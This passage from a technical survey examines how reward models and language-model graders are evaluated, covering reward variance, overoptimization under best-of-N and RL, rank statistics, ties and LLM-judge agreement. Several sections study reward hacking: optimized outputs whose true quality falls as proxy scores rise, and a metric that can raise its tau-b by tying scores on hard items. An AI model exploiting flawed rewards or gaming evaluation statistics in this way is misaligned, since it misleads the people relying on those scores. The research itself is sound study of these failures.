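*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that best-of-N uses the reward model to rerank answers rather than as a training objective. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only has to learn the true reward up to an order-preserving transformation, since the aim is to find better responses. Preserving order is enough for best-of-N but not for PPO and other policy-gradient methods.

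In policy-gradient training, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the simplest case, each answer y has its own adjustable number z(y) that sets its probability π(y). The program changes it in proportion to

π(y) × [r(y) − r̄]

where r̄ is the average score of the language model's answers to that prompt. Suppose a language model gives two answers equally often. If they score 1 and 0, the expression is 0.25 for the better answer and −0.25 for the worse one. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, it is 0.005 and −0.005. The order is the same but the push is fifty times weaker. Adding a constant to both scores changes nothing, because r̄ rises by the same amount, so the missing zero does no harm here.

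Score differences can also affect the model that training produces. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from the original language model. The penalty is a coefficient λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. Training that fully optimizes this objective multiplies the original odds between two answers by exp((r₁ − r₂)/λ), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores. With λ = 0.5, a lead of 1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer by 7.4, while a lead of 0.1 multiplies them by only 1.2.

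If the score differences are all too small by the same factor, a developer can compensate by scaling up the scores or lowering λ. Gao and colleagues thought such rescaling probably had no effect on their training runs, which used no penalty and an optimizer that adjusts for scale. A single multiplier cannot help when a reward model separates terrible answers from mediocre ones but gives nearly equal scores to all the answers a particular language model is likely to produce.

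### A perfectly accurate but slow teacher

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when reward variance is low. Reward variance is the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers that a language model gives to a prompt. The time training takes to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start. If V is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound holds for the true reward as well as for the reward model's own scores.

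A reward model can order every answer correctly and still have very low variance, because it can give all the likely answers almost the same score. Training can then take arbitrarily long. Razin and colleagues also constructed the opposite case, a reward model that gets almost every pair wrong but scores one very good answer far above the rest. Training quickly makes that answer more likely, which raises the true reward. Both results assume exact gradients and very small steps. The comparison between the two reward models also assumes that every answer has its own adjustable probability, which is not how language models work.

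Experiments with a real language model, Pythia-2.8B, gave similar results. Razin and colleagues used a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from other models, and made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. All scores were on the same overall scale.

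| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward. But with longer training, the imperfect reward models stopped helping sooner, and the true reward could start to fall.

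After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both kinds of answer. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy does not establish a general rule. Razin and colleagues say that accuracy is desirable because inaccurate reward models are easier to exploit.

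High variance alone isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models and several language models, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in true reward. Which reward model worked best depended on the language model. This follows from the theory, because the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one language model's answers and nearly identical scores to another's. This dependence may also help explain the lineage effect in *RewardBench 2*, but that study did not report reward variance.

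Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy is always optimal for best-of-N. The squeezed reward that trained Pythia so slowly would therefore select the same answers as the true reward.

### When more optimization makes answers worse

Even a reward model that works well at first can fail under enough selection pressure. Gao and colleagues measured this with a reward model of 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of them, and then optimized language-model outputs against the smaller reward models. The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the gold score followed

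- best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000 and then confirmed it in an experiment with N up to 60,000.

Under the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at N = 100, the gain would be gone by about N = 5 million. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance.

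Random noise alone cannot explain the fall. Suppose the true reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed. When the reward model's score rises, the true reward then rises by a fixed share of that amount, however hard one optimizes, so it grows more slowly than the score but never falls. The share depends only on pairwise accuracy and is about 35% at an accuracy of 70%, 65% at 80% and 90% at 90%.

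Gao and colleagues did observe losses, so the errors must have had some other structure, such as a group of bad answers with very high scores. Wen and colleagues later found that reward models with similar accuracy could have different effects under best-of-N, with some causing almost no fall in true reward and others a clear fall.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) shows that a reward model's own scores can be misleading. It compared three reward models using best-of-N with N up to 405. The standard Bradley–Terry model gave its chosen answers the highest scores of the three, but those answers had the lowest gold scores.

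Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The formula is derived from a simplified model in which rewards are independent and normally distributed. It closely fitted the results of tests with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and smaller ones of 0.6 to 4 billion. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 35%, so adding data brings slow improvement. The formula also implies that K should grow with log M. For best-of-N, K is close to log N − 1, so the largest useful N grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

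### Checking benchmarks against use in 2026

Newer benchmarks often report how well they predict results in use, but the choice of measure can make a weak correlation look strong. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports an NDCG of 0.92 for best-of-N and 0.93 for PPO. NDCG gives most weight to the top of a ranking. Spearman's rho for the same comparisons is only 0.26 and 0.37. One of the benchmarks it outperforms has an NDCG of 0.66 and a rho of 0.09 for best-of-N, so NDCG can be fairly high even when the rankings almost completely fail to agree in order.

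The measure of how well a reward model works in use can also be weak. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogues, compares its ranking of reward models with their best-of-16 results, but it scores the chosen responses by BERTScore, a measure of textual similarity. The paper acknowledges that BERTScore does not fully capture whether a response is therapeutically appropriate.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied generative reward models, which write out reasons before choosing between two answers. Two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored less than one percentage point apart on each of three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used each to train the language model Qwen3-8B. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the language model kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

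The difference seems to come from how the two reward models reach correct choices. In one example from the paper, a person describes a presentation that went badly, and a reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply but gives the reply's bulleted list as the reason. A benchmark counts that choice as correct, but in training the same preference rewards bulleted lists even in unsympathetic replies. On HelpSteer3, one of the three benchmarks, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that did not match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

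Lai and colleagues then counted a choice as correct only if the reasons given for it also matched a reference explanation. This stricter score had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained language models' results across benchmarks, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, several of which Lai and colleagues had trained to do well on the stricter score. The score also partly measures agreement with the language model Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched them.

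One of their comparisons does not depend on Gemini's judgement of the reasons. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model purely to choose correctly raised its accuracy on *RewardBench 2* from 82.7% to 89.2%. The language model trained with the more accurate version averaged 57.6 on the final tests, slightly below the 58.1 for the one trained with the original.

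## Which rank statistic, computed over which comparisons?

Most reward-model benchmarks count every reversed pair as one mistake, whether it involves the best answers or the worst. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau give no extra weight to the top of the list either, which is why the evaluator that ranked the worst of 1,000 candidates first still had a rho of 0.994. Other statistics are easier to compare on a smaller version of that example.

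Suppose an evaluator orders 100 candidates correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. It reverses only 99 of the 4,950 pairs, the ones that include this candidate, so tau is 0.96 and rho is 0.94. A second evaluator orders the candidates correctly, except that it puts the best one last. Its tau and rho are the same, but its top pick is the second-best candidate instead of the worst. The table adds four statistics and assumes that the true values are evenly spaced from 0 to 1.

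| Statistic | Worst candidate placed first | Best candidate placed last |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Average-precision tau | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Rank-biased overlap (p = 0.9) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Regret@1 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Regret@2 | 0 | 0.01 |

### Giving the top more weight

Average-precision tau, which Yilmaz and colleagues developed for comparing search engines, goes down the evaluator's list and asks at each position how many of the candidates above it belong there. Let C(i) be the number of candidates above position i that really are better than the candidate at position i. Then

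τ_ap = [2/(n − 1)] × Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1, summed over i = 2 to n

A mistake near the top lowers the statistic more because each position is scored by the fraction of candidates above it that are better, and positions near the top have few candidates above them. In the first example, the only candidate above second place is worse than the one in second place, so that position contributes zero. At position 100, the same misplaced candidate is one of 99 above and has little effect on that position's score. The statistic suits a user who works down a complete list and may stop early. It separates the two evaluators, but the one whose first choice is the worst possible still scores 0.90, which looks like a good result.

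Rank-biased overlap compares the top of one list with the top of another at every depth. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, define the agreement A(d) as the number of items that appear in the top d of both lists, divided by d. The statistic is a weighted average of these agreements:

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × A(d), summed over d = 1, 2, 3, …

Rank-biased overlap runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. The user sets the weighting by choosing p between 0 and 1. The first ten depths get 65% of the weight when p = 0.9, and the first depth alone gets half when p = 0.5. Unlike tau, rank-biased overlap can compare lists that are cut off after some depth or share only some of their items, such as the first pages of results from two search engines.

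It gives both evaluators in the table 0.74 because it only counts how many of the right candidates are present. Nine of each evaluator's top ten belong there, and the score is the same whether the tenth is slightly too low in quality or the worst of all.

Regret@k accounts for that difference, and k should be the number of candidates the user will try. With k = 1, the first evaluator is far worse than the second, but with k = 2 the first evaluator is slightly better, because the candidate it ranks second is the best one. The mean maximum rank violation used for robot simulators also weights ranking errors by the difference in true performance between the misordered candidates, but it gives no extra weight to errors at the top of the ranking.

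Regret@k depends on only a few candidates from each list, so one lucky or unlucky pick can decide the result. It therefore needs averaging over many lists. Rho and tau are steadier because they use every candidate, and they are useful alongside regret for spotting an evaluator whose low regret was due to luck.

### Ties

A grader that marks answers from 1 to 5 can't rank two answers that both get a 4. If it used the five grades equally often, 20% of random pairs would tie. If it gave 60% of answers a 4, 15% a 3, 15% a 5, 5% a 1, and 5% a 2, 41% of pairs would tie.

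Machine translation researchers, who call their evaluators metrics, have worked on this problem for years. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) uses data from the 2022 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where experts marked the errors in each translation. GEMBA, a metric that prompts GPT-4 for a quality score, tied on 47% to 70% of pairs, depending on the languages, meaning it gave both translations the same score. Metric-X, a network trained by regression, tied on less than 1%. The experts' scores tied on 42% to 53%, mostly because both translations were free of errors.

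There are several versions of Kendall's tau for data with ties. Write C and D for the numbers of pairs in the right and the wrong order, as before. Let T_h be the number of pairs that tie only in the human reference scores, T_m the number that tie only in the evaluator's scores, and T_hm the number that tie in both. The two standard versions are

- τ_a = (C − D) / (C + D + T_h + T_m + T_hm)
- τ_b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)]

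Tau-a counts a tied pair as zero, which is what breaking ties at random would give on average. A grader that ties on 70% of pairs therefore can't score above 0.30. Tau-b shrinks the denominator to allow for ties, so it can still reach 1 if the two sets of scores tie on exactly the same pairs. Corsi and Urbano recall that statisticians intended tau-a for measuring accuracy against a reference and tau-b for measuring agreement between two rankings when neither is the reference.

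Both versions treat a tie as missing information about which item is better. This is reasonable when a coarse grader marks two answers 4, but two translations without errors may be equally good, and neither version gives an evaluator credit for recognising this. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the problem with six translations that have 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 errors. One metric estimates 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and another estimates 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

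| Metric | C | D | T_h | T_hm | τ_a | τ_b | Accuracy with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Second | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The last column is the statistic that they propose, the share of all pairs that the metric either orders correctly or correctly scores as equal:

accuracy with ties = (C + T_hm) / (C + D + T_h + T_m + T_hm)

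It strongly favours the first metric, which is wrong about one pair in 15, while the second gives different scores to equally good translations in six pairs. Whether that should count against the second metric depends on the use. Someone who only wants one good translation can use either metric without loss, but someone who wants to know whether a new translation is any better than the old one needs a metric that can score them as equal.

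Metrics trained by regression almost never give two translations exactly the same score, so this statistic would put them at a disadvantage. Deutsch and colleagues correct for this with tie calibration. They count two scores as tied if the gap between them is below a threshold, which they set for each metric to maximize its accuracy.

The choice of statistic can greatly change a metric's rank. Among 18 metrics for English–German translation, the GPT-4 version of GEMBA ranked first by tau-b, sixth by accuracy after tie calibration, and fifteenth by an older WMT version of tau that counts an evaluator's ties as errors. Under that older version, breaking ties at random could have raised the score of another metric with many ties from −0.46 to about 0.15.

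Tau-b can also be gamed. If all the scores for one source sentence are tied, the formula divides zero by zero, and researchers usually leave that sentence out of the average. A metric can therefore raise its average by giving tied scores to the hardest sentences. Deutsch and colleagues showed this by rounding Metric-X's scores into a few wide bands, which raised its average correlation substantially. In the original results, the metric MaTESe averaged 0.281 and Metric-X averaged 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X averaged 0.296.

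Accuracy with ties is always defined, but it needs a baseline. A "metric" that gave every English–German translation the same score reached 53.4%, because that share of pairs was tied, while the best metric reached 60.5%. The calibrated threshold also may not carry over to new data. For Chinese–English, the best threshold on the 2021 data was almost zero and did not suit the 2022 data, in which many more pairs were tied. An acceptance test that sets the threshold on its own reference set will therefore slightly overstate accuracy.

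### When the reference order is uncertain

Pairwise accuracy counts one candidate as better even when the human scores differ so little that the difference might disappear with another set of raters. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) warns that, because of such noise, even an excellent metric should not be expected to reach 100%, and recommends estimating the highest accuracy a metric could reach.

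Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, instead build the uncertainty into the statistic. They compare translation systems, each of which has translated the same set of sentences. For a pair of systems i and j, a permutation test works as follows:

1. Calculate how far system i's average score is above system j's.
2. For each sentence, randomly decide whether to swap the two systems' scores, and recalculate the difference.
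3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and let p be the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

A p near 0 means strong evidence that i is better, a p near 1 means strong evidence that j is better, and a p of 0.5 means that the scores do not separate them. The test is run once with the human scores, giving p_h, and once with the metric's scores, giving p_m. Soft pairwise accuracy is the average over all pairs of

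1 − |p_h − p_m|

| Human p | Metric p | Pairwise accuracy | Soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |

In the second row, neither the human scores nor the metric scores can separate the systems, so a reversal matters little. In the last two rows, the metric ranks the systems in the same order as the humans, but with much lower or much higher confidence.

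Ordinary pairwise accuracy also takes few distinct values. For English–German in 2022, it gave 21 metrics only 11 different scores, including a five-way tie, while the soft version gave each metric a different score. Across six datasets, the soft version found an average of 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics. In 2024, WMT adopted the soft version as its official measure for comparing metrics at the system level.

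One drawback of soft pairwise accuracy as an acceptance test is that it penalizes a metric whose scores separate two systems with more statistical confidence than the human ratings do, even if the confidence is higher because the scores are less noisy and the difference is real. The p-values also depend on the number of sentences, so results from reference sets of different sizes aren't directly comparable. Finally, the permutation test needs many scores per candidate, so it works for comparing systems but usually not for comparing single answers.

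### Within prompts or across them

A correlation also depends on which candidates it compares. Suppose an evaluator scores three answers to each of two prompts.

| Prompt | True scores | Estimates | Rho within the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8, 9, 10 | 10, 9, 8 | −1 |
| Hard | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | −1 |

The evaluator ranks the answers to each prompt in exactly the wrong order. But pooling all six answers gives a rho of 0.54 and a Pearson's r of 0.90, because the evaluator correctly scores answers to the easy prompt above answers to the hard one. This is useless in best-of-N sampling, where all the candidates answer the same prompt.

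The opposite can also happen. If the estimates were 1, 2 and 3 for the easy prompt and 8, 9 and 10 for the hard one, rho would be 1 within each prompt and −0.54 for the pooled answers. Best-of-N would still pick the best answer to each prompt. Reward models can behave like this because their scores can have a different zero point for each prompt.

Deutsch and colleagues distinguish three ways of grouping scores for individual outputs, and comparing whole systems adds a fourth.

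| What the statistic compares | A use that makes the same comparison |
|---|---|
| Answers to the same prompt | Picking the best of N answers |
| One system's answers to different prompts | Finding the prompts that the system handles worst |
| All answers from all systems and prompts | Choosing which answers in a mixed pile a person should check first |
| Average scores of whole systems | Choosing which system to use |

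*V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of comparison for the same evaluator, also called V0. Before a language model writes anything, V0 predicts how likely the model is to solve a given problem. Its input is the problem, 256 earlier problems, and a record of which of those the model solved. Zhang and colleagues tested V0 on checkpoints, which are versions of a language model saved during training, and used the success rate over ten attempts as the reference score.

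One test holds the checkpoint fixed and compares problems using the AUC, which here is the probability that a problem the checkpoint usually solves gets a higher score than one it usually fails. The other test holds the problem fixed and measures pairwise accuracy between checkpoints. An evaluator that used only each checkpoint's overall strength would give every problem the same score for a given checkpoint, so its AUC would be 0.5, but it could still order the checkpoints well. The table shows results for checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

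| Evaluator | AUC between problems | Pairwise accuracy between checkpoints | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each problem's success rate in the previous training pass | 0.835 | 0.419 | 0.445 |
| Value network updated throughout training | 0.840 | 0.675 | 0.113 |
| Value network retrained from scratch at each step | 0.757 | 0.876 | 0.187 |
| V0 | 0.913 | 0.940 | 0.072 |

V0 is best on all three measures, but which of the two value networks comes second depends on the measure. The updated one is better at telling easy problems from hard ones and has the lower error, while the retrained one is much better at telling which checkpoint will do better on a given problem. Comparing checkpoints matters more for routing, where a program sends each problem to one of several models. Telling easy problems from hard ones matters more for deciding which problems deserve more attempts during training,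 although the rule Zhang and colleagues use for this also depends on the predicted probabilities themselves.

On problems that V0 had never seen in training, its AUC fell to 0.710, but its pairwise accuracy between checkpoints was still 0.895. A single pooled correlation would have mixed the results for these two skills.

### Ranking outputs and ranking systems

People often use a grader to decide which of two systems is better when they have checked only how well it compares individual outputs. Suppose system X gives the better answer on 55% of prompts and system Y on the other 45%. One grader judges 90% of prompts correctly, but all its mistakes favour Y. It gives X only 45% of the wins, so it ranks Y first however many prompts there are. Another grader judges only 70% of prompts correctly, but it is equally likely to be wrong whichever system gave the better answer. It gives X 52% of the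 wins on average, which puts X first about 81% of the time with 500 prompts and 99.8% of the time with 5,000.

Averaging over many outputs reduces random errors in a grader's scores, but not errors that favour one system. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested how well graders rank systems. It used eight reward models and ten language models, with each language model prompted in four ways, to score the answers of 63 systems to 500 difficult prompts. It then combined each grader's scores, by averaging or other methods, into a ranking of the systems, and compared this with a ranking based on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous systems.

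The best grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had a tau of 0.83 with the human ranking, and a reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82. Graders that did better on RewardBench, which tests choices between individual outputs, did not always rank systems better. Gera and colleagues caution that some of the mismatch may come from differences in prompting, or from reward models tuned too closely to RewardBench.

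The choice of prompt mattered almost as much as the choice of language model. Asking for a score from 0 to 100 or a verbal rating from "very bad" to "very good" generally worked better than asking for a comparison with a fixed reference answer. The leading results slightly overstate how well the graders agree with the human ranking, because they show each grader with the prompt and method of combining scores that agreed best.

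Gera and colleagues also found graders that consistently exaggerate the gap between strong and weak systems. Such a grader might give a 90% win rate where people would give 70%, and tau would not detect the exaggeration.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured both kinds of agreement on the same data. Five language models judged 4,000 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers from nine systems, and saw each pair in both orders. For individual choices, Han and Kim measured agreement with the human votes using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

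| Grader | Kappa on individual choices | Tau on nine systems | System pairs reversed, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku agreed only weakly with individual votes but ranked the systems much as people did. Part of the weak agreement is noise, since only one user voted on each pair. Averaging does not always produce a good ranking, as the other three graders show. Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8 before running the study, but the actual median was 0.67.

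Bias towards particular systems explains at least part of this. Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's systems, and all five graders rated systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than human voters did. Luna could not reliably reproduce the human preference for 16 of the 23 pairs of systems where that preference was clear, at any sample size tested, up to 100 judgements per pair. These results measure agreement with Arena voters, so they do not show that Haiku's choices were more correct than those of the larger Opus.

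### Outliers and narrow ranges

One very bad candidate can give a useless evaluator a high Pearson correlation with human scores. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) recalculated the Pearson correlations between translation metrics and human scores after removing systems that were far better or worse than the rest.

| Languages | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
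| English–German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| English–Russian | YiSi-2 | −0.77 | 0.13 |
| Gujarati–English | YiSi-2 | −0.57 | 0.82 |

For English–German, YiSi-2 correctly gave the worst system a low score, but with two outliers removed, its scores for the other 20 systems were unrelated to quality. The outliers also hid most of the difference between BLEU, an old formula that counts matching word sequences, and ESIM, a trained network. For English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a bad system, and this single error produced the strong negative correlation.

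Ranks reduce this effect but don't remove it. If an evaluator ordered 20 systems at random but correctly ranked two additional, terrible systems at the bottom, rho would average 0.25 and tau 0.18. WMT used Spearman's rho until 2014, when it switched to Pearson's r because rho heavily penalised metrics for swapping systems of almost equal quality. It later moved to pairwise accuracy, and then to the soft version.

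To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues measure each system's distance from the median human score and divide it by

MAD = 1.483 × median of |s − median(s)|

The outlier rule removes a system if its human score is more than 2.5 median absolute deviations (MADs, scaled by 1.483) from the median. A rule based on the mean and standard deviation can miss an outlier because the outlier affects both. With human scores of 70, 72, 74, 76, 78 and 20, the last system is only about two standard deviations below the mean, but almost 12 scaled MADs below the median.

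They look for outliers only in the human scores, because an unusual score from the metric alone is evidence of a fault in the metric. But removing outliers can still hide a real failure. YiSi-2's correlation of 0.82 for Gujarati–English excludes a system that the metric badly misjudged, so readers need the correlations both with and without outliers.

A narrow range of quality has the opposite effect from an outlier. If an evaluator's errors are independent of the true values, with standard deviation σₑ, its Pearson correlation is

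r = 1 / √(1 + σₑ²/σ_y²)

If its errors stay the same size, an evaluator with a correlation of 0.95 over a wide range of candidates has a correlation of only 0.61 over candidates with a quarter of the spread. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) similarly points out that adding search systems of varied quality can raise a grader's correlation even if the grader can't separate the best ones.

Developers usually need to separate the best systems or compare a new version with the previous one. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests graders on pairs of systems that are close in capability. But a correlation over a few close systems is hard to interpret. When Mathur and colleagues looked at four German–English systems at a time, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four. They found no consistent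 sign that metrics were worse at judging good systems than bad ones.

Reporting pairwise accuracy separately for small, medium and large gaps in true score avoids some of this difficulty. If an evaluator gets 98% of pairs right when the gap is above 10 points and 55% when it is below 2, a developer comparing two nearly equal versions can expect it to do only slightly better than chance, whatever its overall correlation.

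## How do language-model graders do on both tests?

A language-model grader usually marks on the same scale as the people it stands in for, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100, so we can use one set of labelled answers to test both whether it puts answers in the right order and whether its marks are at the right level.

### Four kinds of physics work

Yeadon and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 mark 771 university exam answers, the 1,151 school and textbook answers described earlier, 55 scripts of five short essays each, and 1,400 plots from a laboratory course. Older language models had written all the exam, school and textbook answers. The essays and plots came from both students and language models.

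The table shows results for the average of the five models' marks. The error is the mean absolute error as a share of the marks available.

| Work | Extra material for the graders | Average error | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| University exams | None | 21.6% | 0.70 |
| School and textbook answers | None | 12.7% | 0.85 |
| School and textbook answers | Correct solution | 8.3% | 0.89 |
| School and textbook answers | Wrong solution | 31.6% | 0.77 |
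| Essays | None | 13.4% | 0.09 |
| Essays | Marking guidance | 12.9% | −0.04 |
| Essays | Guidance and five marked scripts | 3.2% | 0.03 |

The entry with the lowest error in the table is for essay marking that ordered the scripts no better than chance, while the entry with the highest error has a rho of 0.77.

The wrong solutions were correct ones with a deliberate mistake, such as a flipped sign or a number ten times too large. They led the graders to give some fully correct answers almost no marks. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the graders could still rank good answers above bad ones. But the graders marked only one answer to each school or textbook question, so this rho compares answers to different questions. If a whole class answered one question and the grader had a wrong solution to it, every correct answer could lose marks, and rho within the class might be much lower than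 0.77.

The graders learned from the five marked essays where human marks usually fall. Their average rose from 53.6 to 64.0, close to the human average of 66.3, and the standard deviation of their marks shrank from 9.8 to 4.3, below the human figure of 6.1. The resulting error was 3.2 marks, but giving every script 66.3 would produce an error of only about 2.3 if the marks are roughly normally distributed. A constant mark does this well because the reference score was the mean of five markers, which varies much less than one marker's marks. For the same reason, the graders' error is not directly comparable with the 6.8 marks by which two human markers differed on average.

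The human markers didn't agree on the order either. Their average pairwise rho was 0.054, and two people drawing marks at random from a normal distribution with the same spread would differ by 6.9 marks on average, about as much as the real markers did. With marks this inconsistent, even scores that matched every essay's true quality would have an expected correlation of only about 0.4 with the markers' average. The study is therefore weak evidence that language models can't judge essays, though it is good evidence that a low error can be worthless.

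The three models that could read the plots did well on both tests when grading them. Gemini had the smallest error, 4.2 marks out of 70, and a rho of 0.88. Claude had a larger error, 6.6 marks, but a slightly higher rho, 0.91.

Disagreement among the models also helped locate their mistakes, but only in some kinds of work. Having a person review the 20% of school and textbook answers on which the models disagreed most would catch 59% of the total error. On the plots, this method did no better than choosing at random, and on the essays it did worse.

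### Two consistent graders with a weak order

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) tested two small models that can run locally, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. A version of GPT-2, a very small and old language model, had produced the answers by answering 100 questions in three ways. Nine people also scored every answer, and their average was the reference score. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

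| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.258 (0.145 to 0.367) | 0.303 (0.194 to 0.405) |
| Mean absolute error | 27.71 (25.67 to 29.89) | 18.64 (16.96 to 20.45) |
| Bias | +23.04 (20.30 to 25.72) | +9.54 (7.04 to 12.00) |
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |

Qwen's marks are clearly closer to the human ones, but the intervals for rho overlap widely, so the evidence that Qwen also ranks better is weak. Much of the difference in error comes from Llama giving higher marks. Subtracting 23 points from all of Llama's scores would remove the average bias but leave its rho at 0.258.

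The same grader can also do better on one kind of question by error and on another by correlation. Qwen's error was smallest on questions about following instructions, at 16.4 points, but its Pearson correlation with the human scores there was only 0.15. On factual questions its error was larger, at 19.5 points, but its correlation was 0.68.

Noise in the human scores can't explain these results, because the nine people's scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. Repeating the grading doesn't help either, since both models gave almost the same score each time. The two models' scores had a rho of 0.48 with each other, higher than either had with the human scores, so agreement between two graders can come from shared errors.

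### An improvement 2.8 times as large

A grader can also rank items well but give them misleading scores. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) examines attempts to make decompiled code readable. A decompiler turns a finished program back into source code, but one full of meaningless names. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote this code with descriptive names and comments, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the usefulness of both versions from 1 to 5.

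As a check, one person rated 20 pairs of raw and rewritten functions without knowing the study's hypotheses. Across the 40 ratings, rho between the person's scores and the grader's was 0.77.

| | Person | Grader | Grader minus person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 3.00 | 1.30 | −1.70 |
| Rewritten code | 4.25 | 4.75 | +0.50 |
| Improvement | 1.25 | 3.45 | +2.20 |

Rewriting the code raised both the grader's and the person's scores, but the grader's rose 2.8 times as much. The grader scored the raw code too low and the rewritten code slightly too high. Both errors pushed the two groups further apart, so they left the order mostly intact.

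The rho of 0.77 is also less informative than it looks, because half the ratings are of raw code and half are of rewritten code. A grader that gave all raw code one score and all rewritten code a higher score would not distinguish between any two rewritten functions, but it would still have a rho of at least 0.87 with any person who rated every rewritten function above every raw one.

The human rater's scale may be the inaccurate one. The rater was a volunteer with no experience of analysing decompiled programs, and when they rated four pairs a second time, only a quarter of the ratings were exactly the same. Asjad treats the result as a disagreement between two unvalidated instruments, and recommends checking graders on effect size as well as ranking.

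### Should studies report correlation or agreement?

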